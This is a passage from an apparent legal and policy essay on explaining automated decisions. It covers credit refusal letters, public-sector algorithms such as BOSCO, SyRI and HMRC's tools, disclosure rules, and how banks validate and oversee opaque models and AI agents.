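| Income | 110 | 100 | 105 |
| Age of car | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 460 | 505 | 565 |

Compared with all applicants, she lost 55 points on missed payments, 40 on debt and 20 on length of residence. Compared with those who just passed, she lost 35 on debt, 15 on length of residence and only 10 on missed payments, because many of those applicants had missed payments too. The bank may use either comparison. If it chooses the second and gives two reasons, it might write:

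> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons are debt relative to income and length of residence.

The missed payments no longer appear among the reasons, although a clean record would have earned her 70 more points and she was only 40 short. Neither method tests which facts would have changed the outcome. The commentary forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't require a specific number of reasons and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

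The woman could also find the mistake in her credit report. A lender that used the report must tell her that she can get a free copy from the agency, and the copy should list the missed payments. But she would need to order it even though the bank's reasons give her no cause to suspect her payment record.

The letter also doesn't have to say what was wrong with a factor. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. But it has to name a factor it actually scored, such as the age of her car, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

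The commentary is more precise than European law about decisions that combine a model with human judgement. If the applicant fails the scoring stage, the reasons the lender gives her must come from the score. If she passes it and a loan officer then turns her down, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls into a grey area and the officer reviews the application and refuses her, they must come from both. A lender therefore can't cite the officer's impressions in place of the score when the score alone decided the outcome.

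### Complex models and the withdrawn circular

With a scorecard that only adds up points, comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants gives exactly the SHAP values for that reference. Boosted trees don't assign points to each factor, so this comparison can't be made. The CFPB accepts other methods if they produce "substantially similar" results, but it is hard to judge similarity without a result to compare against. A lender could use SHAP, but the reasons it gives might change if it chose a different reference or retrained the model.

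In announcing a May 2022 circular on complex models, the CFPB (2022) stated that lenders have to give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. A lender that couldn't explain its model would therefore have to change the model or stop using it for such decisions. In a later circular, the CFPB (2024) concluded that lenders could not tick a reason on its sample letter if none of the listed reasons was accurate.

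The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. It withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, for reasons that had little to do with credit models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that nobody should rely on unlawful guidance, and that even lawful guidance should be reinstated only if it is necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* refers readers to the centre's guide to the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

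The regulation that the circulars interpreted is still in force, and it makes no exception for complex models. Lenders must still give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes to the regulation, effective July 2026, and none of them concerns the refusal letter. A copy of the sample letters that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still has a section for the principal reasons. A lender that writes "the algorithm refused you" therefore still breaks the rule, but the bureau no longer has a published statement applying it to algorithms.

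However, one of the 2026 changes makes the letter less useful. The bureau removed the regulation's "effects test", which could make a lending practice unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, even unintentionally. Suppose length of residence excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group. An applicant could still learn from the letter that the lender uses this factor, but would find it harder to challenge under the regulation.

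### British law since 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to refuse a loan automatically, unless it uses especially sensitive data such as health records. However, it must give the applicant information about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

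A decision counts as automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. The Act doesn't spell out what "information about the decision" has to include, so a British bank might try a short letter:

> We refused your application by automated means because your credit score was below our minimum. You can send us your comments, ask a member of staff to review the decision, or contest it.

An American lender could not give the low score as its reason. The woman would have to comment without knowing what to address, and might well explain her debts but not mention the missed payments.

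She could learn more by asking, because British law still entitles people to a copy of their data and, for automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved. But the Court of Justice gave both of its rulings after Brexit, so British courts may consider them but don't have to follow them. A British court could decide that a credit agency's score is only a preparatory step, or that a general description of the scorecard counts as meaningful information.

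### Explanation or justification?

All of these rules concern how a lender reached its decision. Górski thinks lawyers have concentrated too much on this. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, which other people can then test, but nobody expects her to describe the mental process that led to her decision. If she consults an expert, she can't just write that the expert decided, even if judges rarely depart from such advice. He thinks a bank that buys a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

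A bank would then have to set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument from these to the refusal. Górski cites official European guidelines under which an organisation should tell people which data it uses and why it considers the data relevant. He also reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

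American refusal letters illustrate his complaint. "Age of automobile" may be an accurate reason, but an applicant can't argue with it unless she knows why older cars should count against her. The German law at issue in the SCHUFA case went a little further. It allowed lenders to use a score only if a scientifically recognised method showed that the data behind it were relevant, and if those data did not consist of addresses alone. But it didn't require anyone to show applicants the evidence.

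A bank can justify a refusal without revealing what its model did. In the example, it could write that people whose debt payments take up 35 percent of their income often struggle to repay. That is a sound reason for caution, and the woman might accept it, but she would never find out about the missed payments.

The Austrian case shows that this risk is real. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting sounded reasonable, but it accompanied a very good score, while the assessment the phone operator received had led to a refusal. The CJEU said the company would have to explain how it had obtained the actual result. The contradiction would not have been exposed if the company had been required only to give good reasons, whether or not they were the real ones.

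American courts have also accepted a separate justification for a decision as a substitute for an explanation. Górski recounts that they did so with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and whose workings are a trade secret. If the judge's reasons would support the sentence on their own, a defendant can hardly show that the COMPAS score made it longer.

The comparison with judges is also weaker because one judge's unstated motives affect only the cases she hears, and a higher court can overturn her, whereas a model applies the same pattern to everyone. If a model gives lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods, a bank could send thousands of them letters that each give valid reasons, and no single letter would reveal the pattern.

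Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a justification as well as a technical explanation, so the objection applies mainly to lenders that would offer only a justification. But he is content for the model's exact workings to stay hidden from the customer, and he suggests that a language model could write the justification from the case file and the output of explanation methods. He acknowledges that language models make things up, and proposes adding rules written by experts. Those rules might keep the stated reasons consistent with the bank's policy, but wouldn't ensure that they were the actual reasons for the score.

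A better rule would require the lender to check what changed the result by running the model again, then tell the applicant what it was and why it deserves its weight. In the example, the bank might write that two missed payments had lowered the woman's score by 70 points, and that 12 percent of past borrowers with such a record had defaulted, compared with 4 percent of those without one. She could dispute the first part by proving that the payments were not hers. An applicant who had in fact missed two payments could ask whether the 12 percent default rate also applied to people with her income.

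## What must a regulator disclose about its own models?

American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. A public authority that fines a firm, closes it or refuses it a licence normally has to give reasons whether or not it used a model, because the firm can't choose to deal with a different authority.

Administrative law ties the duty to give reasons to two others. The regulator must let the firm respond before deciding, which requires telling the firm the case against it. If the firm goes to court, the regulator must also defend the decision, and a judge can only review reasoning that has been stated. For EU bodies such as the markets authority ESMA, Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing, access to one's file and a statement of reasons.

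If an inspector closes a bakery because of mouse droppings in the flour store, the baker can dispute that finding, even if a model chose the bakery for inspection. The baker would have nothing to dispute if the authority closed the bakery because a model gave it a risk score of 87 out of 100.

The duty to give reasons makes it hard for an authority to base a decision on a score it can't explain. But it doesn't oblige the authority to reveal a model it uses to choose where to send inspectors, which is how regulators use most of their models. People who want to know about those models have to rely on human rights law, freedom of information laws and rules on what agencies publish.

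### When the score is the reason

Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the progress of each teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, and divided the difference by its margin of error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the bottom group. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

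Nine Houston teachers and their union sued over scores calculated by software. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2017) compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the controllers' urine samples, so they couldn't have them retested, and an earlier court had held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a second test. Similarly, the teachers knew in general how the software worked but couldn't check their own scores. Even their expert, who saw much more of the code than a teacher could, failed to reproduce the scores.

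The district couldn't check the scores either. SAS treated its formulas as trade secrets, and the district admitted that it never audited the results. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have had to pay SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's scores.

The judge did not think SAS had to reveal its formulas. He wrote that if an agency makes important decisions with a secret algorithm and people can't defend themselves, the remedy is to overturn the policy, "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The agency then bears the consequences of the secrecy, which it can avoid by buying a different product.

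However, the judge was concerned only with whether the software had calculated each score correctly from the right data. He rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were an irrational way to measure teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". An agency could therefore comply with this ruling while using a bad formula, if people could check the arithmetic.

The opinion only allowed the teachers' claim to proceed, and the two sides settled before trial, as Education Week (2017) reported. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

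In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, considered a data protection law that would let authorities make individual decisions with an algorithm alone. The law's opponents argued that officials would give up their own judgement, and that if the algorithm kept learning, they wouldn't know which rules it was applying.

The Council upheld the law but required safeguards. The authority has to tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. If the person appeals to the authority, officials can't decide the appeal using the algorithm alone. A court can demand to know how the algorithm works. The algorithm must not use sensitive data such as health records.

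The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules can't be the sole basis for a decision unless the authority checks and approves the changes. An amendment from the Assemblée nationale uses the same wording about a detailed and intelligible explanation. Its stated purpose was to stop authorities from automating decisions with algorithms they can't explain, such as deep learning.

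The Council expressly barred only models that revise themselves from being sole decision-makers. The boosted trees that priced motor insurance, for example, do not revise themselves once the insurer has trained them. But an authority that used such a model to decide cases would still have to explain each result, and a list of several thousand small numbers is detailed but not intelligible. The ruling therefore probably excludes many opaque models as sole decision-makers, even if they never change.

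The Council dealt with secrecy much as the Houston judge did. If an authority can't describe its algorithm without revealing a legally protected secret, it may withhold the description but may not base a decision solely on the algorithm.

### Opening the code

Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025 and ordered the government to hand over a program's source code. The program, BOSCO, checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill and sends the answer to the electricity company. The legal scholar Susana de la Sierra Morón writes in *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* (El Derecho) that BOSCO had refused some people who may have been eligible, and that they have to complain under consumer law because the company that applies the discount is private.

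In 2018 the transparency foundation Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's specifications, test results and code. Spain's transparency council granted access to the specifications and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld its decision. The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) overruled them on the code in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

Civio (2025) gives the winning side's account of the Court's reasoning. BOSCO decides automatically and gives no reasons, and a mistake in its rules can deny the discount to thousands of people, whereas an official who misreads a form harms one. The government's claim to intellectual property was weak because it owned the program and had no plans to sell it. Its security experts argued that releasing any code creates vulnerabilities. The Court replied that accepting this argument would prevent anyone from ever obtaining the code of any public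 program. Outside experts might also find weaknesses that the government had missed.

The Court required judges to weigh the specific risks in each case, so Civio's view that the ruling now applies to every public algorithm that affects citizens seems too broad. BOSCO was also an easy case in that reading the code would not help a household cheat, since the law already sets the conditions for the discount.

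Despite the victory, Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025. Source code would also reveal much less about a machine-learning model than it would about BOSCO. BOSCO's code contains the rules it applies, but a neural network's code mostly describes how to combine thousands or millions of learned numbers, which are usually in a separate file.

The article *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that authorities should be as open about their algorithms as about their regulations, because both settle in advance how officials will decide. This is convincing for a program like BOSCO, which applies the same conditions to every household. It is less convincing for a list of firms to inspect, because firms have to know the rules they must follow, but a regulator doesn't have to announce which firms it will check.

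### When the model only chooses whom to check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to find possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It combined up to 17 categories of data from several public bodies and gave people points for signs of risk, with more points for less likely signs. Anyone whose total exceeded a cut-off became a potential hit, and the labour inspectorate could file a risk report after an analyst had reviewed the case. In one official example, a person had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and had registered several vehicles within a short time.

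The Hague District Court (2020), in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878*, found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if nothing came of it, although the government argued that officials still had to investigate before acting. The report could stay in a register for two years, the police and prosecutors could learn of it on request, and nobody had to tell the person. A ranking that an inspectorate uses once and then deletes would presumably affect people less. The court based its ruling on the right to private life, so a company on an inspection list would find the ruling harder to rely on.

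The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that authorities may use risk profiles to look for it, but objected that nobody outside the government could check SyRI. The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree with tested indicators, but it disclosed neither the indicators nor the model, because people could then adapt their behaviour. It gave the court no other way to verify the description. The judges therefore couldn't tell whether the description was accurate, or whether SyRI, which the authorities had used only in areas they considered problem districts, was biased against poor people and immigrants.

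The court found the SyRI law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that it had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case. The court left room for a better-designed system, but it required insight into the indicators and the model, "or at least" further legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it. SyRI had few such safeguards. No independent body reviewed a project before it started, and the group that advised on projects consisted of organisations with their own interest in catching fraud.

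### Refusing to say whether a tool exists

Sometimes an authority won't even confirm that it uses AI. Tom Elsbury runs a business specialising in British tax relief for research and development. His contacts had shown him letters from the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), that contained American spellings and sometimes didn't match the facts of the claim. In December 2023 he asked HMRC whether its compliance team for this relief used large language models, and if so, how.

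HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, because disclosure could harm tax collection. It later changed its position and refused to say whether it held any. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the British freedom of information law, accepted this refusal in ICO's *HM Revenue and Customs* (2024). He reasoned that uncertainty about HMRC's tools helps to deter fraud.

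Elsbury appealed and won. The First-tier Tribunal (2025), in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*, found that HMRC had offered arguments but no evidence that an answer would increase fraud. HMRC had also confirmed twice that it held the information, and the tribunal found that it could not take this back.

The tribunal also thought the secrecy could do harm. Claims for the relief had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 a year to 66,000. Elsbury said some small companies were repaying relief worth £5,000 to £10,000 because they didn't want to deal with letters that seemed to come from an AI. The judges found it plausible that the fall was due as much to discouraged honest companies as to deterred fraudsters. But they heard only from Elsbury, because the Commissioner did not attend, and nobody tested how much of the fall had other causes.

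The ruling required HMRC to say whether it held the information and then either release it or give grounds for refusing, which was less than the headlines suggested. The Commissioner's office said it would not appeal, according to City AM's *HMRC must disclose AI involvement in tax decisions*.

HMRC then answered that the team did not use generative AI, which it had not approved for letters to taxpayers. Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI* reports that sources told the Financial Times some caseworkers had used it anyway and HMRC had disciplined several people. Both accounts may be true, because an authority can accurately describe its official tools without answering the taxpayer's question about whether an AI wrote the letter.

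HMRC has since become much more open about its ambitions. In April 2026 its head of AI said that HMRC had rolled out 29,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and wanted to be the most AI-enabled tax authority on the planet (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*).

### What agencies have to publish

Elsbury waited about 20 months for a ruling, and Civio waited seven years. Rules that make agencies publish information in advance could spare others the wait.

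The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted such rules for enforcement in December 2024, in *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (Recommendation 2024-5). It advises agencies to consider whether a tool will "produce an output that agency decisionmakers can understand and explain". By this standard, it isn't enough for a data scientist somewhere in the agency to understand the model. The IRS's corporate model would probably do badly on this point, since the officials who review its selections never see the scores.

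But this is one of seven things to consider, not a condition for using the tool. An agency could use the tool because it is efficient, even after concluding that its officials can't explain the output. The Conference also has no power to enforce its advice.

Its advice on disclosure is more specific. Agencies should list on their websites the tools they meaningfully use to investigate, inspect or audit, along with the sources and nature of the data. When they notify a firm of an audit or inspection, they should specify whether a tool provided "a meaningful basis" for it. A company might then read:

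> An algorithmic tool provided a meaningful basis for selecting your return for examination.

The company would know that it could ask about a model, but not that its repair costs had affected the model's output. The IRS does almost the opposite of what the Conference recommends on data, because the training data is blacked out in the published audit of its corporate model.

The recommendation relied partly on Biden-era guidance that told agencies to notify people when the use of AI affected their rights. In April 2025 the Trump administration's White House budget office replaced that guidance with new memos, which The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement* describes as promoting innovation while keeping safeguards for civil rights and privacy. Agencies must still test high-impact systems, assess their effects and offer human review where appropriate,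 but notice is no longer among the minimum requirements. They still publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, though a search of the IRS's entries for "enforcement" found nothing.

Since 2024, central government departments in Britain have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. Each record describes what the tool is for, how staff use it, what data it needs and what could go wrong. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records across government as of January 2025. Nobody had a complete list of the tools that needed a record, so the count alone is weak evidence of how well departments complied.

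Canada's directive on automated decision-making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions. Before launching one, a federal department must assess the system's likely impact and publish the result. It must also tell people that it uses the system and explain afterwards how and why it reached a decision, in more detail when the possible impact is more serious.

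French law gives an affected person the most detail. An authority that bases an individual decision even partly on an algorithm must say so. On request, it must also explain the algorithm's role, the data it used, and the factors and weights it applied in that person's case. Authorities with at least 50 staff must publish the rules of their main algorithms. But many regulators use models to detect offences, and authorities can withhold information that would hinder that detection.

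| Rule | What the public can read | What the affected person learns | Main weakness for inspection models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Recommendation 2024-5 | Tools in use, and the sources and nature of their data | Whether a tool was a meaningful basis for the action | Agencies can ignore it |
| White House guidance (2025) | Yearly inventory of AI uses | How to get human review, for some high-impact uses | Entries may not mention enforcement |
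| British transparency records | Purpose, data, human role and risks | Nothing about her own case | Few records by January 2025 |
| Canadian directive | Impact assessment | How and why the department decided | Explains decisions, but an inspection may end without one |
| French code | Rules of the main algorithms | Factors and weights in her own case | Exception for detecting offences |

None of these rules would reliably tell a company which fact led an authority to inspect it.

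### Does disclosure help people evade the rules?

HMRC and the Dutch government both argued that people who know how a model works can avoid being flagged by it. They failed to prove this in court, but they are sometimes right. Suppose a tax authority expects a company to claim £100,000 for repairs, and its model flags any claim above £300,000. If the company has spent £100,000 and knows the limit, it can claim £299,000. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it saves £49,750 without being flagged.

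Random audits wouldn't do much to prevent this. If the authority audits 5 percent of companies at random and fines cheats an amount equal to the tax they evaded, the company still gains on average:

0.95 × £49,750 − 0.05 × £49,750 = £44,775

With that penalty, the authority would have to audit half of all companies at random to make cheating unprofitable, so it has a good reason to keep the £300,000 figure secret.

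The argument for secrecy is much weaker for other facts. Suppose a labour inspectorate's model adds points when a building firm has no trained scaffolders. A firm that learns this and trains some lowers its score by doing what the inspectorate wants. A firm also can't do much to change its age or trade. Secrecy is mainly useful for facts that firms can easily misreport or disguise, so a regulator should have to show that its model depends on such facts before withholding everything about it.

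Secrecy also protects some models less than regulators may expect. Elsbury noticed a pattern because he saw letters to many different companies. An accounting firm that handles hundreds of audits a year could similarly work out what tends to trigger one and advise its clients accordingly, which a bakery audited once in ten years couldn't do. Companies with the best advisers may therefore be the most likely to learn a secret threshold.

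### What to publish and what to show only a reviewer

A regulator doesn't have to choose between publishing the whole model and publishing nothing.

| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's purpose, and how staff use its output | Everyone | It doesn't show anyone how to lower a score |
| Types and sources of data | Everyone, in general terms | People can look for errors in their records |
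| Share of selected cases with a violation, compared with random checks | Everyone | It shows whether the model finds more than chance would |
| How to complain or appeal | Everyone | People can't use a route they don't know about |
| Violations missed in each sector | Reviewers | It shows where the regulator rarely catches anyone |
| Exact indicators, weights and thresholds | Reviewers | Firms could stay just below a limit |

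Even a list of data sources can be sensitive. One that leaves out foreign bank accounts, for example, may suggest where to hide money. When a model decides a case instead of starting an inquiry, the affected person needs to know the weights and thresholds, even if they are sensitive. An authority that can't disclose them should not let the model decide, as the French Constitutional Council held.

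For the information in the last two rows, a court or an auditor can examine the model in confidence. In Elsbury's case, the tribunal had a closed file with HMRC's more detailed reasons. It gave him only the gist of them, published its decision and put the sensitive parts of its reasoning in a confidential annex. A court could likewise check whether a model is the simple decision tree that the authority describes, and compare its results for rich and poor neighbourhoods, without publishing its thresholds.

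Reviewing confidential reasons only works if the reviewer is demanding. The Information Commissioner had also relied on HMRC's confidential reasons and found them sufficient, but the tribunal saw unsupported claims. Elsbury couldn't respond to reasons he wasn't allowed to read, so the result depended on whether the reviewer asked for evidence.

The reviewer should also be able to run the complete model on real cases, using the version in place when those cases were decided. The Houston teachers' expert saw much of the code but couldn't reproduce a score because he lacked other parts of the system.

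Courts usually see one dispute at a time, whereas auditors can examine all of a model's selections. The tax inspectorate TIGTA did this when it counted how many partnerships selected with the help of the IRS's model turned out to owe nothing more. It published the results without showing companies how to avoid audits. Spain had no independent body to check that programs like BOSCO worked properly, and its Supreme Court cited this as one reason why public access to the code mattered so much. A regulator has a stronger case for keeping its model's thresholds secret if an independent body regularly checks the model.

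## What can stand in for understanding when a model stays opaque?

Banks already check their models independently through model risk management. Developers document a model, staff who did not build it validate it, managers challenge its results, and someone monitors it for as long as the bank uses it. This process works best when the validator can read the model.

Suppose a bank replaces the scorecard it uses for small-business loans with a neural network. The scorecard's documentation could contain the whole model, including the points for years in business and existing debts. The network's documentation can describe the data and the training, but not the rule that turns a bakery's accounts into a 6 percent risk of default, because nobody knows it.

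Validation gets harder for the same reason. A validator could ask why the scorecard gave extra points to firms that own their premises. The network has no such entry, so she has to rely on tests. Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. The Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a presentation to banks, warns that this may not reveal a problem if all of the data come from an unrepresentative sample. For example, if every loan in the data dates from years of low interest rates, the network can pass the test and still fail when rates rise.

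Managers should question a model's assumptions when its results don't make sense, but a neural network has no stated assumptions to question. A strange result may also be right. International capital rules require a bank's estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch authorities who found that AI sometimes gives unintuitive estimates that turn out to be better. Some models update themselves as new data arrive, and the Bank of England thinks checking these every six months may not be often enough.

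The rules are also strictest for the models that are hardest to explain. Banks rate the risk of each model, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements. Complexity raises the rating, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, counts a lack of explainability as complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the rules therefore make explainability matter more, "somewhat ironically", for models that lack it.

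Asking for more evidence about a riskier model is reasonable, but some of this evidence can't exist, so the bank has to give up the model, ask for an exception or find a way to rate it lower. The Bank of England found inventories that listed AI models as low in complexity although the banks' own policies put them at medium or above. This may have been careless record-keeping, but banks have an obvious incentive to underrate their models.

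### The rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, the main guidance on model risk was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until three banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices.

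The new guidance makes it easier to validate an opaque model. When examining a model's theory is impractical, a bank can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. The first option looks doubtful, because Bank of England researchers found large errors when they applied four explanation methods to four types of model, using data for which they knew how important each input really was. In three of the 16 rankings, the input in second place was really 35th or 36th. The researchers blame correlated inputs, which are common in real data. Comparing models is probably safer, because it tests their predictions without relying on explaining how the models produced them.

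The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also withdrew the handbook booklet that covered whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use. In November it published a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. OCC (2026) suggests rating each use by its possible consequences instead of its technical sophistication. A simple program that can make payments might then get a stricter rating than an advanced model that only helps with drafting.

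Explainability is one of the factors a bank may consider under the OCC's supervisory framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework isn't binding on banks. Many smaller banks answer to state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks. The agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

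Canada's rules are broader. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers every kind of model at all federally regulated banks and insurers. It bans no technique, but a firm has to consider how much explainability a model needs and whether a black box needs "alternative controls". The firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if the model's stakeholders justify using it anyway. The second option could become a loophole, because the stakeholders include the people who built the model and those who want to use it.

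The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, takes a similar approach in its consultation paper *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The proposal would have firms adopt more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or consider compensating controls. The United Arab Emirates is stricter about vendor models. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a bank there must not treat such a model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it.

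### An exception for models that perform better

The Canadian guideline and the FSB's paper leave open how far controls can make up for a lack of understanding, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more specific. In principle, they say, banks should use readable models for critical decisions, or at least explain opaque ones adequately, and justify any extra complexity. They would allow exceptions for models that can't be explained well enough but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They argue that banning such models could keep banks from managing their risks better.

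The exception would apply only if the shortfall in explainability is limited. It might therefore cover a boosted-tree model, but probably not a large language model that decides on loans. The least explainable models most need an exception but are the least likely to get one, which seems right if the safeguards are imperfect.

The bank would first have to show that its network is better than the old scorecard. Suppose it tests both on 1,000 past loans, and they disagree on 60. The network is right on 35 of these and the scorecard on 25. If the two were equally good, the network would still do at least this well about one time in eight, so the result doesn't clearly show that the network is better. A result of 350 to 250 on a larger test would be much more convincing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't say how large the advantage has to be, but they suggest comparing the models in a variety of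 scenarios.

The bank can also keep running the scorecard after it adopts the network, and have a loan officer look at the cases where the two models disagree. This can catch an odd decision by the network, but not mistakes that both models make, which are likely if they learned from the same loans.

A bank can test a model's stability by running the same application through it repeatedly, or by making a trivial change to the application. If the bakery's estimated risk of default jumps from 6 to 15 percent because its turnover is £1 higher, the model is unreliable. But a stable model can be consistently wrong. The labour inspectorate's model that rated cleaning firms as low-risk would have passed any such test.

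Independent testers can catch problems that the developers overlooked or preferred not to look for. They can do less if a vendor withholds details of its model. If they use only the bank's data, they may miss whatever those data leave out.

**Automatic halts.** Suppose the bank normally refuses 250 of its 1,000 weekly applications, and automatically stops the network if refusals fall below 200 or rise above 300. If a fault sets every applicant's income to zero and refusals jump to 900, the halt stops the network. But if an update makes the network refuse 40 sound firms in one town and accept 40 weak ones elsewhere, the network keeps running because the total is still 250.

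A halt also requires another way to make decisions. The Bank of England suggests approving a fallback model in advance, and OSFI suggests keeping a retired one for this purpose. A lender would have to keep testing the fallback, because a scorecard that suited borrowers five years ago may not suit them now.

**Stricter capital floors.** Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Under the international Basel III standards, the total can't fall below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula would require. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest raising this floor for opaque models, or allowing these models only for certain types of risk.

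Suppose the standard formula requires £80 million for the bank's small-business loans and the network's estimates imply £32 million. Suppose also that the floor applies to these loans alone, although the real one applies to the bank's total. The ordinary floor would require £58 million, and a stricter floor of 85 percent would require £68 million. If the loans really need £60 million, only the stricter floor is enough.

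Unusually, a floor helps even if nobody discovers what is wrong with the model. But it protects only against estimates that are too low overall. The bank could hold £68 million and still refuse sound bakeries while lending to failing builders. If the standard formula also underestimates the risk, the floor will be too low. The higher the floor, the less the bank gains from developing a better model.

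A bank that can quickly stop using a model can limit the harm once someone has found a fault. The ability to withdraw a model doesn't help anyone find the fault, though, and it doesn't help the firms the bank has already refused.

### Outcomes, records and reviewers

An outcome audit compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the network gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5 percent risk of default, and 50 of them default. It looks perfectly accurate. But if 500 of the borrowers are shops and 500 are builders, the defaults might be divided like this:

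| Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 500 shops | 25 | 10 |
| 500 builders | 25 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

The network's rates have been too high for shops and too low for builders, given their risk. An audit of each sector would reveal this, but smaller groups soon contain too few borrowers to show such errors reliably. If the network estimates a 5 percent risk of default for each of 20 roofers, the bank expects one default. Even if their real risk is twice as high, there is a 39 percent chance that no more than one will default.

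Outcome audits are also slow, because a loan may take years to go bad, and they leave out applicants the bank refused. They can miss rare disasters too. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework therefore suggests monitoring both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm.

A decision log is the kind of record a court needs to review a case years later. It can also expose careless reviewing, such as a loan officer confirming 200 refusals in half an hour. But if a bakery applied for a loan, the log would show that its risk was rated at 6 percent without explaining why.

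A human reviewer can notice facts that the model doesn't have. She might learn that the bakery's sales fell only because it closed for two months to install new ovens. She is less likely to catch a plausible mistake, as the experiment with caseworkers in Los Angeles showed. Reviewing is also expensive. Spending 15 minutes on each of the bank's 1,000 weekly applications would take 250 hours a week, or about seven full-time staff.

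AI agents can take many steps without waiting for approval, so the number of steps to review quickly becomes unmanageable. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 officials from the Bank of England and the FSB questioned the reliance on a human in the loop and suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has also said that having a human in the loop for everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

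An executive who will be blamed for a bad model has a strong reason to look for its faults, perhaps a stronger one than a junior reviewer with 100 cases to clear. But accountability doesn't show her where the faults are, so she still needs tests and audits. The OCC's framework includes a compromise, a "human on the loop" who monitors the system and can intervene but doesn't approve each action. This person can stop a series of bad payments, though usually only after the first has gone through.

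Several firms have asked for a more general change. At meetings summarised in Bank of England (2026), participants said that validating models by their inner workings was not tenable for increasingly complex AI, and they wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. Firms naturally prefer requirements they can meet, but they are right that nobody can validate a large language model by examining its inner workings. That is a reason to test it thoroughly, and may also be a reason not to use it to decide on loans.

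### Can validation replace reasons?

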